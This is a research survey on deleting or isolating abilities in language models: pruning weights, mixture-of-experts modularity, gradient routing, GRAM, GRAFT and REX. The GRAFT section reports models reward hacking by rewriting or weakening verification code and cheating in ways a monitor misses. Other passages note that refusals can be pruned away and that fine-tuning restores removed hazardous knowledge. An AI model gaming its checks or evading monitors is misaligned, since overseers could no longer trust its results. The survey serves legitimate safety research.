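*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent reductions in harmful answers. Its method deletes individual weights instead of whole components, but it also tests the idea that harmful answers depend on a small part of the network.

They first collect safe and unsafe answers from the model itself and label them with a separate classifier. They then score every weight on both sets:

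score = |weight| × total size of the weight's input while the model writes the answer

importance = score on unsafe answers / score on safe answers

Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a total input of 12 on the unsafe answers and 4 on the safe ones. Its scores are 6 and 2, so its importance, the ratio of the two, is 3. A weight of 2 with a total input of 10 on both sets has scores of 20 and 20, so its importance is 1. The method removes the first weight before the second, although the first contributes less overall. Except for the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero, the size of the weight cancels out of the ratio, so the method ranks weights almost entirely by the activity of their inputs.

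At each step, the method deletes 10% of the weights in one component and recalculates the scores. It stops once it has deleted at least 3% of the model's parameters. A slower version tries several sequences of deletions and keeps the best. The table shows its results. Another language model scored usefulness from 1 to 10.

| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | False refusals (%) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
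| Mistral-7B | 22.8 → 1.17 | 22.7 → 46.0 | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2 → 4.33 | 17.7 → 25.3 | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8 → 3.83 | 16.3 → 24.3 | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.67 → 1.00 | 42.5 → 65.0 | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, with weakened safety | 20.2 → 3.67 | 43.0 → 24.3 | 8.61 → 7.13 |

The deletions also made Mistral-7B harder to attack. Four automated jailbreak methods succeeded 46% to 54% of the time against the original model and 1% to 22% against the pruned one. But all five models became less useful, and four of them refused more harmless requests. Mistral-7B refused almost half of the harmless requests.

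The way Si and colleagues counted unsafe answers may make the pruned models look safer than they are. They counted an answer as unsafe only if the classifier flagged it and it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, which included "illegal" and "unethical". A reply that called something illegal and then explained how to do it would therefore have counted as safe. If the deletion made such warnings more common, the measured rate of unsafe answers would fall further than the real rate.

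Si and colleagues also did not include a random control. They did try spreading the deletions evenly over all components in a single pass, which left 11.2% of answers unsafe and cut usefulness to 2.70. This shows that the distribution of deletions matters, but both versions used the same scores. Deleting the same number of random weights from the same components would show whether the scores matter.

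Pruning did not seem to impair Mistral-7B's processing of harmful requests. The pruned model predicted the words of such requests about as well as before, but it gave a much lower probability to the first word of a harmful answer and a higher probability to a refusal. Its refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. The deletion may therefore have changed how the model begins its reply more than it changed the model's stored knowledge. A relearning test would help distinguish these two effects.

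Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, compared a targeted deletion with a random one. They studied models that had become less safe than ordinary chat models after being trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to reason at length. The 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 45% of requests from JailbreakBench, and the 8-billion version to 33%. The researchers suspected that the reasoning training had masked the models' refusals without erasing them.

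To test this, they ranked the models' weights, which the paper calls neurons, by importance, once on reasoning problems and once on safety data. They then deleted the weights that ranked in the top 40% for reasoning but outside the top 30% for safety. Both models became clearly safer, whereas deleting 20% at random made little difference.

This is good evidence that the choice of weights mattered, with two reservations. The targeted set could contain from 10% to 40% of the weights, depending on how much the two rankings overlap, so the random set may have been a different size. The researchers also took their safety data from AdvBench and chose the cut-offs using results on JailbreakBench, then reported results on the same two benchmarks, so the improvement on unfamiliar requests could be smaller.

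Li and colleagues give no reasoning scores for the pruned models, so it is unknown how much reasoning ability the pruning removed. They also trained small adapters to make the original model's internal response to a harmful prompt resemble the pruned model's response to the same prompt with a safety reminder attached. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 1% of JailbreakBench requests, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 92% to 91%. The reminder may account for some of the safety gain.

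### Removing one ability and keeping the rest

A company that wants to withhold one dangerous ability needs a narrower deletion than one that changes refusals in general. The most selective deletions of whole components come from *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, whose mathematics heads appeared earlier. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and finding the five most important by removing them one at a time would take 5,120 tests. The paper's method needs 100 or 200, because it removes many heads at once and works out which ones were responsible:

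y = Φx + noise

Here y lists the change in accuracy in each test, Φ records which heads were off, and x is the unknown effect of each head. The method looks for a solution in which most heads have no effect. Suppose that in a model with four heads, removing heads 1 and 2 lowers accuracy by 30 points, removing 1 and 3 also lowers it by 30, and removing 2 and 4 doesn't change it. The simplest explanation is that removing head 1 lowers accuracy by 30 points and removing the others has no effect, so three tests are enough for four heads. This assumes that the effects of different heads add up, which may not be true when self-repair occurs.

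The next table gives the effect of removing five heads, as the range across six Llama and Qwen models.

| Ability | Fall on the target test (points) | Fall on general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 22.8–60.5 | 0.2–1.3 |
| Programming | 6.9–49.0 | 0.7–3.7 |
| Swearing | 21.8–80.0 | 0.1–1.5 |
| Rhyming | 17.4–32.7 | 0.5–3.6 |

Deleting the heads found with GSM8K also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points, so their effect wasn't specific to one set of questions. Deleting two of them caused most of the drop. Earlier researchers, using a different method, had found that one of these two heads attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. A safety control needs this kind of independent reason for choosing which component to delete.

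The collateral loss may be larger than the table shows, because all four general tests offer a fixed set of answers and could miss damage to longer writing. The search also found a few heads that the model needs for almost every task. Removing one head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered mathematics scores by 81.3 points, programming by 63.4 and the general tests by 37.9, and the model often repeated itself. The researchers excluded such heads from the task-specific sets.

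The method worked much less well on hazardous knowledge. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found no set of heads whose removal greatly lowered the WMDP score, and the heads they found for the three subjects overlapped.

In smaller Llama models, removing one head reduced accuracy on WMDP almost to the level of guessing. It had the same effect on accuracy on MMLU, which covers ordinary academic subjects, but scores on three other tests barely changed. The researchers concluded that the head helps the model answer multiple-choice questions about knowledge, whether hazardous or not. An operator who tested the model only on WMDP would have thought that this head held all the dangerous knowledge.

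When an ability is spread over many components, an edit may have to be spread as well. *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) trains small corrections to the weight matrices throughout Llama-3.2-1B. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so correcting a 2,000-by-2,000 weight matrix takes 8,000 numbers instead of 4 million. Training narrows the gap between the probabilities of a right answer and a wrong one, and penalizes any effect on ordinary text. The method adds corrections to the model instead of deleting parts, but an operator could switch them on and off in the same way.

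Fu and colleagues tried to remove 24 abilities, one at a time. The original model had a perplexity of 11.12 and an average score of 0.497 on a mixed set of tasks. These are six of the results.

| Ability to remove | Accuracy on that ability (%) | Perplexity afterwards | Mixed tasks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 82.5 → 57.5 | 11.05 | 0.513 |
| Mathematical computation | 100.0 → 0.0 | 11.11 | 0.516 |
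| Moral reasoning | 94.4 → 19.4 | 11.21 | 0.480 |
| Common sense | 94.9 → 56.4 | 12.42 | 0.379 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1 → 24.1 | 17.18 | 0.426 |
| Text generation | 100.0 → 77.8 | 50.60 | 0.415 |

Removing part of the model's translation ability did not measurably harm its other abilities, but removing a similar amount of its ability to generate text more than quadrupled perplexity. This is probably because almost everything a language model does depends on generating text.

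The most dramatic result, the fall in mathematics accuracy from 100% to zero, may not show that the ability was removed. Under the paper's stated measure, an answer is right if the model ranks the correct token above one particular wrong token. A model with no mathematical ability should therefore get about half the answers right by chance. A model that gets none right must consistently rank the wrong token higher, which means it still distinguishes the two.

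Fu and colleagues also compared their trained edits with eight established ways of locating important components. For each method, they added noise to the ten highest-scoring components. On a task of identifying who received an object, this raised perplexity from 11.1 to between 19.7 and 210, while the trained edit raised it only to 11.2. The comparison shows that knowing where an ability is concentrated isn't enough to remove it cleanly. It doesn't show that the eight methods found the wrong components, because adding noise is a crude intervention.

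### Families of experts in a large model

Mixture-of-experts models look like the best candidates for clean removal because they consist of separate modules. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria tested this in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026), using Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters. Each layer has 128 experts, and the router picks eight of them per token. They recorded which experts the model used for different kinds of text and assembled six families of 16 experts, three for languages and one each for mathematics, programming and general reasoning. They fixed the families and the rules for judging them before removing anything.

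A family counted as a module if it passed two tests. Masking it had to raise the model's loss on its own kind of text by at least two standard deviations more than masking 16 random experts did. The largest side effect on another kind of text also had to be no more than a third of the intended effect. The table gives the rise in loss in nats. A rise of one nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.

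| Family | Effect on its own text | Random-expert threshold | Largest side effect | Largest side effect allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.12 |
| Programming | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.16 |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – |

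Five of the six families beat the random control, so the experts chosen for them from the routing records do matter for their subjects. On the second test, which measured collateral loss, Chinese failed clearly, programming failed by 0.009, and Spanish passed by 0.002. Once Salomone and colleagues allowed for statistical uncertainty, only Arabic still passed. They got the same result when they repeated the experiment at higher numerical precision.

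The results also depended on how the model was tested. Removing the mathematics experts seemed to affect mostly mathematics when measured by the likelihood the model gave to correct solutions. But its accuracy at solving problems fell by 16 points in mathematics and 11 points on a general exam, so the side effect was about two-thirds as large as the intended effect. Removing the programming experts made the model much worse at predicting the text of programming problems, but it solved as many of them as before. The accuracy tests used only 25 mathematics problems, 80 exam questions and 60 programming problems.

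The way the researchers built the families may have made modules harder to find. They seem to have identified each expert by its number and masked that number in every layer. But expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 30 in the next, so choosing experts separately for each layer might have given cleaner families. As a check, Salomone and colleagues ran the same routing analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B and recovered the separate language and task groups that others had reported. That check compared which experts the model used and did not test the effect of removing them.

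No family in this experiment concerned harmful requests. Arabic has its own script and vocabulary, which may make it unusually easy to separate. Knowledge of dangerous viruses shares its language and much of its reasoning with ordinary biology, so the mathematics and programming results are probably a better guide than the Arabic results to what an operator could expect.

### Why activity is a poor guide to necessity

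An expert's activity is how often the router uses it, and its necessity is what the model loses without it. Measuring necessity requires removing the expert. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared activity and necessity in Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and Gemma-4, three models that accept images as well as text.

Qwen3-VL routed image tokens heavily to 727 experts, 11.8% of the total, but almost never routed text tokens to them. These experts received about a quarter of all image-token routing, so they looked like the model's visual system. Removing all 727 lowered accuracy on five tests of visual perception by an average of 0.8 points, compared with 2.4 points for removing the same number of random experts.

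In a second comparison, Ge and colleagues removed two groups of experts with similar activity. They took the 16 experts in each layer that image tokens used most and split them into 344 that only images used and 424 that text also used. The first group handled 16.5% of the image tokens' routing and the second 17.7%. Removing the first group lowered scores by 0.7 points over eight tests, while removing the second lowered them by 31.5 points.

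The second group mattered for its work on text. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point when the researchers removed those 424 experts only for image tokens, and by 30.0 points when they removed them only for the question and answer. Even with every expert off for the image tokens, Qwen3-VL lost only 3.0 points on the five main tests, although it became noticeably worse at reading text in pictures.

Gemma-4, by contrast, lost 25.5 points without any experts for image tokens. Removing just the experts used only for images lowered its score by 1.0 point, the same as removing random experts. The model therefore needs some experts to process images, but not specifically the ones that specialize in them.

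One reason that masking an expert can fail to remove a function is that another expert can take over. Suppose experts A and B have learned the same function and each handles half of the relevant tokens. If an operator masks only A, the router sends A's tokens to B and the output doesn't change. Masking only B has no effect either, but masking both removes the function.

Training can also cause an expert to be heavily used for reasons unrelated to the task. Developers usually push the router to spread tokens fairly evenly across experts. Because image tokens are numerous, sending them to experts that aren't needed for text is an easy way to even out the load. Kimi-VL balances the load with a learned adjustment to the router's scores. When Ge and colleagues switched off the adjustment, the number of experts used almost only for images fell from 144 to 53, with no clear change in the model's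 answers. Load balancing had therefore produced most of the apparent visual specialists.

The dispensable experts received the detailed parts of each picture, not blank background, and their outputs were about as large as those of other experts. Measuring output size would therefore not have identified them as dispensable.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested such measures directly in the text models OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They ranked experts in four ways, including by how often the router chose them and how large their outputs were. At each of 200 positions in a text, they removed the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked active experts separately and compared the damage to the next-word prediction. If a ranking were useful, removing the higher-ranked expert would do more damage.

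None of the four rankings reliably predicted the damage in any model. Across 60 combinations of ranking, layer and model, the difference was always less than 0.23 standard deviations. If the differences followed a normal distribution, the higher-ranked expert would matter more at no more than about 59% of positions, compared with 50% by chance. The only reliable predictor was the router's weight for that token, and only in OLMoE's last layer. An operator can't use this weight to choose experts in advance, because it isn't known until the model runs.

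Engmann and colleagues suggest that rankings of experts appear to work because almost any choice of which experts to remove does little harm. In the first ten of OLMoE's 16 layers, removing seven of the eight active experts at one position raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average. A rise of 0.083 nats lowers the probability of the right word by about 8%. In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431 nats. Because these tests removed experts at only one position, they don't show that an operator could leave the experts off for a whole conversation. When Cheng and colleagues switched off half of OLMoE's experts at every token, the model could no longer solve any school mathematics problems.

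Switching experts on gives a similar result. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) identified the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B used most for religious words in Chinese and forced neutral English text through them. Religious words became 7.1 times as likely as when the text went through random experts, but their total probability was still below 1%, and the model wrote much the same text as before. An expert can therefore be linked to a topic and still have little influence on what the model writes. The experts used for clock times had a larger effect. When text was forced through them, 79% of the characters in the output were digits.

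A rarely used part can also be essential. A backdoor may depend on neurons that stay inactive on ordinary data, as Liu and colleagues assumed in 2018. A component that controls whether a reply begins with a refusal might act on only a few tokens in a conversation, so it would look unimportant in any average over ordinary text.

### Located edits compared with untargeted ones

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested four methods that locate an ability before editing the model, and found no clear benefit from this extra work. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as facts about film directors, and models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters. They usually compared the methods with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal response to chosen text without first locating the knowledge.

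The first method splits a model's weights into small pieces that each do one job. Proud and Fram tested it at six settings on 34 facts in a 67-million-parameter model. Weak deletions left the facts in place, and stronger ones damaged the model's recall of neighbouring facts or its performance on general text. The method sometimes selected the same pieces for different facts.

A related method did somewhat better on film facts in Qwen3-1.7B. Deleting the parts it located was more selective than deleting random ones, but accuracy on the target facts fell only from 90% to between 66% and 70% before accuracy on other film facts began to fall too. RMU lowered accuracy by about 70 points. Proud and Fram didn't measure RMU's side effects at that depth, so the comparison isn't fair, but the located edit was too weak to be useful in any case.

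The third method, PISCES, edits internal features associated with a concept, such as Harry Potter. Its edits withstood retraining better than RMU's did. As a control, Proud and Fram applied the same edit to randomly chosen features. Several of those models also withstood retraining, although they had lost less of the target knowledge in the first place. The resistance may therefore come from the type of edit rather than its location.

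The last method erased the model's input vectors for particular names, which cut recall of the related facts to 6%. Importing vectors from a similar model restored recall to between 77% and 82%, though those vectors may have carried some of the facts. The method also requires each name to be a single token. Only one of the 307 names that Proud and Fram checked was a single token in Qwen3's vocabulary.

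They also found problems that would affect edits of any kind. One is that a model may fail one type of question and pass another. After RMU edited a late layer, Qwen3 models ranked the right completion of a geography fact first only 47% to 60% of the time, but they still favoured the right answer every time when asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate.

Narrow edits were easy to control but also easy to undo when Proud and Fram tried to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to program in Perl without harming its Python or Bash. Editing one layer reached a modest target cleanly in all five runs, but retraining on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance each time. Editing more layers reached the target cleanly in at most two runs out of five. In one run that edited all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, leaving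 little room to stop at the right moment.

A third problem affects small edits to weights but not deletions. Developers often train a network at high numerical precision and release its weights at a lower one. Rounding can then undo any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's value. A deleted weight is exactly zero, which rounding doesn't change.

Proud and Fram conclude that removing abilities after training isn't yet enough to make an open model safe. A company that doesn't release its weights has less reason to worry about their retraining results, but would still have to deal with knowledge that resurfaces when someone changes the form of the question.

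### Deleting the parts behind refusals

Deleting parts of a model can also remove its refusals if they depend on only a few neurons. One countermeasure, ABS-Align, aims to train models so that safety depends on more of the network.

Proud and Fram's experiments suggest that training of this general kind helps against some changes and not others. They trained Qwen3-8B to keep refusing while they suppressed the internal signal most closely tied to refusal. When they tried to remove that signal after training, the models still refused 89% to almost 100% of the test questions, while models with ordinary refusal training refused none. A short round of fine-tuning defeated both kinds of training. Refusals that survive the loss of a few parts would also be useful to an operator who switches parts off on purpose.

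An operator can remove dangerous knowledge without damaging other abilities only if the knowledge sits in a few parts that those abilities don't use. Proud and Fram think much of the difficulty of removing knowledge this way arises because pretraining spreads related concepts across shared parameters. They plan to try confining a subject to removable parameters as the model learns it.

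## Trials of parts trained to be removable

Proud and Fram planned to confine knowledge of a subject to removable parameters during training, and other researchers have already tried this. Those researchers choose the removable part before training and control which text can change it, so they don't have to search for the knowledge afterwards. They also have a reason to delete that part in particular, which researchers who pick parts of a finished model often lack.

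### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed the method that most later work builds on. In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token, and the training software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. This number is the weight's gradient, and the software uses it to adjust the weight slightly. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the text:

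new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

On virology text, for example, the mask could be 1 for a reserved group of neurons and 0 for all the others. The model would still use all its neurons to make the prediction, but training on that text would update only the reserved ones. After training, the developer would delete the reserved neurons.

Developers can't label every relevant document, so it matters where the model stores what it learns from unlabelled ones. Suppose the model should give the word "capsid" a score of 10 in a certain context. The score is the sum of the outputs of a shared neuron and a reserved neuron, which both start at zero. Ordinary training raises each output to 5, so deleting the reserved neuron leaves half the score. With routing, labelled text can change only the reserved neuron, whose output rises to 10. If the same context then appears in an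 unlabelled document, the score is already right and training has no error to correct, so the shared neuron's output stays at zero. Deleting the reserved neuron then removes the whole score. If the developer had filtered out the labelled text instead, the shared neuron would have learned the word from the unlabelled document.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It is only partial, because labelled and unlabelled text arrive mixed together and the shared neurons learn some of the material before the reserved neurons have fully learned it. Absorption can also extend to tokens that were not routed. In a 303-million-parameter model, the researchers routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

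The researchers then tried to remove a topic from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added neurons to the model, routed tokens from the forest stories to them, deleted the neurons after training and repaired the model with a few training steps on other stories. When some of the forest stories had no label, this removed more of the topic than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data. With half of the forest stories labelled, it raised the loss on forest stories by about 0.5, compared with about 0.3 for filtering, according to *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, an essay in favour of the method. But the model also got worse at predicting other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed. When every forest story had a label, filtering was the most resistant to retraining.

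The same experiment also tested a design with two separate modules, only one of which ran for each story. The forest module never helped predict unlabelled stories, so it couldn't absorb anything from them. Deleting it removed knowledge of forests only when every forest story had a label, which supports the explanation.

A more realistic trial had weaker results. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss more on ordinary web text (1.94 nats) than on hazardous-biology text (1.69 nats). The researchers then repaired the model by training it on ordinary text, and retrained it on two biology examples. After this, perplexity on biology text was about 20% higher than before the deletion, and perplexity on ordinary text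 was 3% higher.

### Selective gradient masking and the relearning test

Cloud and colleagues applied their masks at the outputs of chosen layers, which still let some information from the labelled text reach shared weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, masked the gradients of the weights themselves in every layer, according to the label of the text. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology.

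| Text | Weights used to predict | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved ones | Shared only |

The last rule teaches the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero after training.

To test whether the knowledge was really gone, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the model on text that was half biology and counted the steps until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia. They ran the same test on a model treated with RMU and on two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

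| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. The model needed about two-thirds that much biology text to recover, which suggests that it was relearning most of the subject. But part of its resistance may come from being slightly weaker overall. In the later stages, it recovered similarly to a weakly filtered model that the researchers had stopped training early, at the same general loss.

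In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues measured how much the shared weights learned from unlabelled text. They trained models on English and Spanish stories, reserved some weights for Spanish and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The shared weights learned about as much Spanish from these 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, or 0.7% as many. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Unlabelled Spanish text also produced larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than in the shared ones, as expected under absorption.

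Those models are tiny, and removing a whole language is easier than separating dangerous biology from ordinary biology. The Wikipedia model was also too small to give meaningful scores on a test of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP.

### GRAM: a switch for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small group of neurons to every feed-forward part for each subject:

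output = core(h) + m(1)·module1(h) + m(2)·module2(h) + …

The core is the ordinary feed-forward part. The model has no router, and the operator sets each m to 1 to switch that module on or 0 to leave it off.

During training on virology text, the core and the virology module both ran. The module learned from every batch, but in the main experiment the core learned from only about half of them. A higher share would make the complete model better at virology but would also put more of that knowledge in the core, where switching off the module can't remove it. On general text, the core learned from every batch, and in a fifth of the batches a randomly chosen module also ran and learned, so that the core would work with modules on or off.

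The main model had 800 million parameters. It was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues compared it with five models trained on filtered data. The data for one model included none of the four subjects, and the data for each of the others included a different one.

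The GRAM trials measured performance by compute ratio. Suppose an ordinary model trains on all the data for 100,000 steps. If GRAM with its virology module off predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 40,000 steps, its compute ratio for virology is 0.40. Because this measure uses the probability the model gives to the right word, it also registers right answers that the model now only ranks lower. It doesn't show whether the model could help someone carry out a dangerous task.

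GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on general text, switched-on subjects and switched-off subjects, and it used a fifth of the total training compute. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, the compute ratio for one removed topic was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. For one retained topic, it was 0.99 with both.

GRAM also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. This relearning test was mild, using about half a million tokens on the removed subject, little more than 1% of the amount in the training data. Shilov and colleagues, by contrast, continued fine-tuning until the knowledge had returned. Roland and colleagues say their test models a limited adversary, and they expect even filtered models to recover partly with more data.

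A simpler method, which trains the core on filtered data, then freezes it and trains a small adapter for each subject, did as well as GRAM in the main comparison. GRAM did better in two other tests. In the first, the researchers switched on all four modules together and performance on virology stayed the same, but combining all four adapters made the model worse at everything. In the second, they removed the labels from half of the training data. The compute ratio for the removed subjects was then 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either adapters or filtering, because both of those methods treated unlabelled text as general text.

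Roland and colleagues repeated the main comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and the compute ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and the largest GRAM model did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept. Despite the falling ratio, larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out in a July 2026 blog post.

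The post also leaves open how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, and that training could strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic had not used GRAM in any production model and was not sure it ever would. It seems to have announced no change since.

### GRAFT: removing a habit of cheating

A removable part can also hold an unwanted behaviour. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that pass a test, and the model may learn to cheat the test, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers can penalise answers that a monitor flags as cheating, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

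*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAFT, which uses the monitor only to decide which weights to change. GRAFT adds two adapters, called "retain" and "forget", to a trained model. An answer that the monitor flags keeps its reward but changes only the forget adapter, with a gradient twice the usual size. An unflagged answer changes both adapters. Training on separate problems that offer no chance to cheat changes only the retain adapter. At the end, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

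Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles in which the model returns both a solution and the code that checks it. A monitor caught answers that replaced the check with one that always passes, but missed two subtler ways of cheating. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model stopped using the first trick and instead removed a rule from the check in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, the complete model used the first trick in up to 38% of its answers, and deleting the forget adapter brought all kinds of cheating close to zero. On puzzles where cheating was impossible, the remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before this training. Choosing which adapters to train on each answer mattered, because a version that trained both on every answer still cheated about 22% of the time after the deletion.

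This doesn't show that the forget adapter absorbed the cheating that the monitor missed, because hardly any cheating went undetected. The complete model already earned its reward with the first trick, so it had little to gain from other tricks. Undetected cheating did occur in some simpler tests with a 135-million-parameter model, and GRAFT reduced it, but in those tests the researchers also penalised flagged answers during part of the training. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak and did not find the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

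The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which involved cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating attempts had labels. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the one trained with GRAFT cheated on none of 99 new tasks. A model trained only on honest attempts cheated on about 30%, and one trained with GRAFT but without routing cheated on about 80%. Without that prompt, most methods produced little cheating, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers trained each model only once.

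GRAFT can also remove useful skills. Honest, unflagged answers change both adapters, so removing the forget adapter may also remove part of what the model learned from them. In several tests, the model did worse at its intended task than one trained with a simple penalty.

### REX: moving knowledge into new experts

The methods for removing knowledge described so far require a developer to train a new model. Jin and colleagues designed REX to move knowledge in a mixture-of-experts model that has already been trained. Their main example is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers with 256 experts each and uses eight experts in each layer per token.

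In every layer, REX counts how often the router picks each expert on hazardous-biology text and on general text. Suppose the router picks expert A for 30% of biology tokens and 28% of general ones, and expert B for 12% and 3%. REX would choose B before A because B has the larger difference, even though the router picks A for more biology tokens. REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences in each layer, which adds 320 experts to the model. It also weakens the originals, by half in this case, so that they compete less with the copies for biology tokens.

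The second step is further training with masked gradients. General text can change only the original experts, and biology text only the new ones, which stay masked while the model processes general text. Both kinds of text train the router, while attention and the shared experts that process every token stay fixed. For biology on Qwen3.5, the researchers set the learning rate of the new experts to zero, so these remained copies with a little added noise. The separation in that model came from weakening the original experts, training them on general text, and teaching the router where to send each token.

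Two additional losses train the router. The first sets a minimum for the new experts' share of the routing weight on biology text and a maximum on general text:

biology text: 6 · max(0, 0.75 − share)

general text: max(0, share − 0.02)

If the new experts receive a share of 0.60 on biology text, the loss is 6 × 0.15 = 0.9. The second loss keeps them out of the top eight on general text, since once training is over nothing masks them in the complete model. It requires the highest-scoring new expert to stay at least 0.1 below the lowest-scoring original expert that still gets a place:

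30 · max(0, 0.1 − (lowest chosen original − highest new))

With scores of 1.50 and 1.45, the gap is 0.05, so the loss is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. In the three models tested, this training raised the new experts' share on biology text from 17–27% to 65–76%.

Jin and colleagues then delete the new experts, a step they call excision. Next, they apply RMU to the experts in three early layers to remove the remaining knowledge. The table shows how each step affected Qwen3.5. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

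| Version of Qwen3.5 | Hazardous biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| After the router training, all experts on | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| Cleanup alone, on the original | 41.6 | 81.8 |

Deleting the experts lowered the biology score by 18.9 points and left the model with about two-thirds of its original margin over random guessing. Cleanup lowered the score by another 30.5 points. Cleanup alone, which is ordinary unlearning, produced most of the same reduction with a smaller loss on MMLU.

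The experts seem to hold knowledge of biology specifically. In the random-expert control described earlier, none of the five random deletions lowered the biology score by more than 1.5 points, and MMLU scores were about the same whichever experts were deleted. But Jin and colleagues ran that control only on another model, Intern-S2, before any cleanup. Deletion also had a much smaller effect in Gemma 4, lowering the biology score from 76.2% to 70.2% and the cybersecurity score from 49.6% to 48.1%.

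They also put the new experts back into the cleaned-up Qwen3.5, which raised its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%, and they conclude that those experts store the knowledge. But the cleanup had scrambled the other experts in three layers, and the new ones let biology tokens bypass most of that damage. Part of the recovery probably comes from this bypass, so the 18.9-point drop before cleanup is a better measure of what only the new experts contribute.

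### What survives fine-tuning

The strongest argument for deletion is how the model behaves after further training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life-science material removed.

| Version | Biology score before (%) | Biology score after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| REX, new experts put back for fine-tuning and then deleted again | 32.4 | 42.8 |
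| REX, fine-tuned without the new experts | 32.4 | 63.0 |
| Cleanup alone | 41.6 | 78.8 |
| RMU, the best of nine unlearning methods | 44.1 | 78.3 |

The headline comparison, a rise of about 10 points for REX against 34 for RMU, applies to a developer who finishes training a model before releasing it, because only the developer can put the experts back. The second row, where the score rose by almost 31 points, applies to someone who downloads the public version and fine-tunes it.

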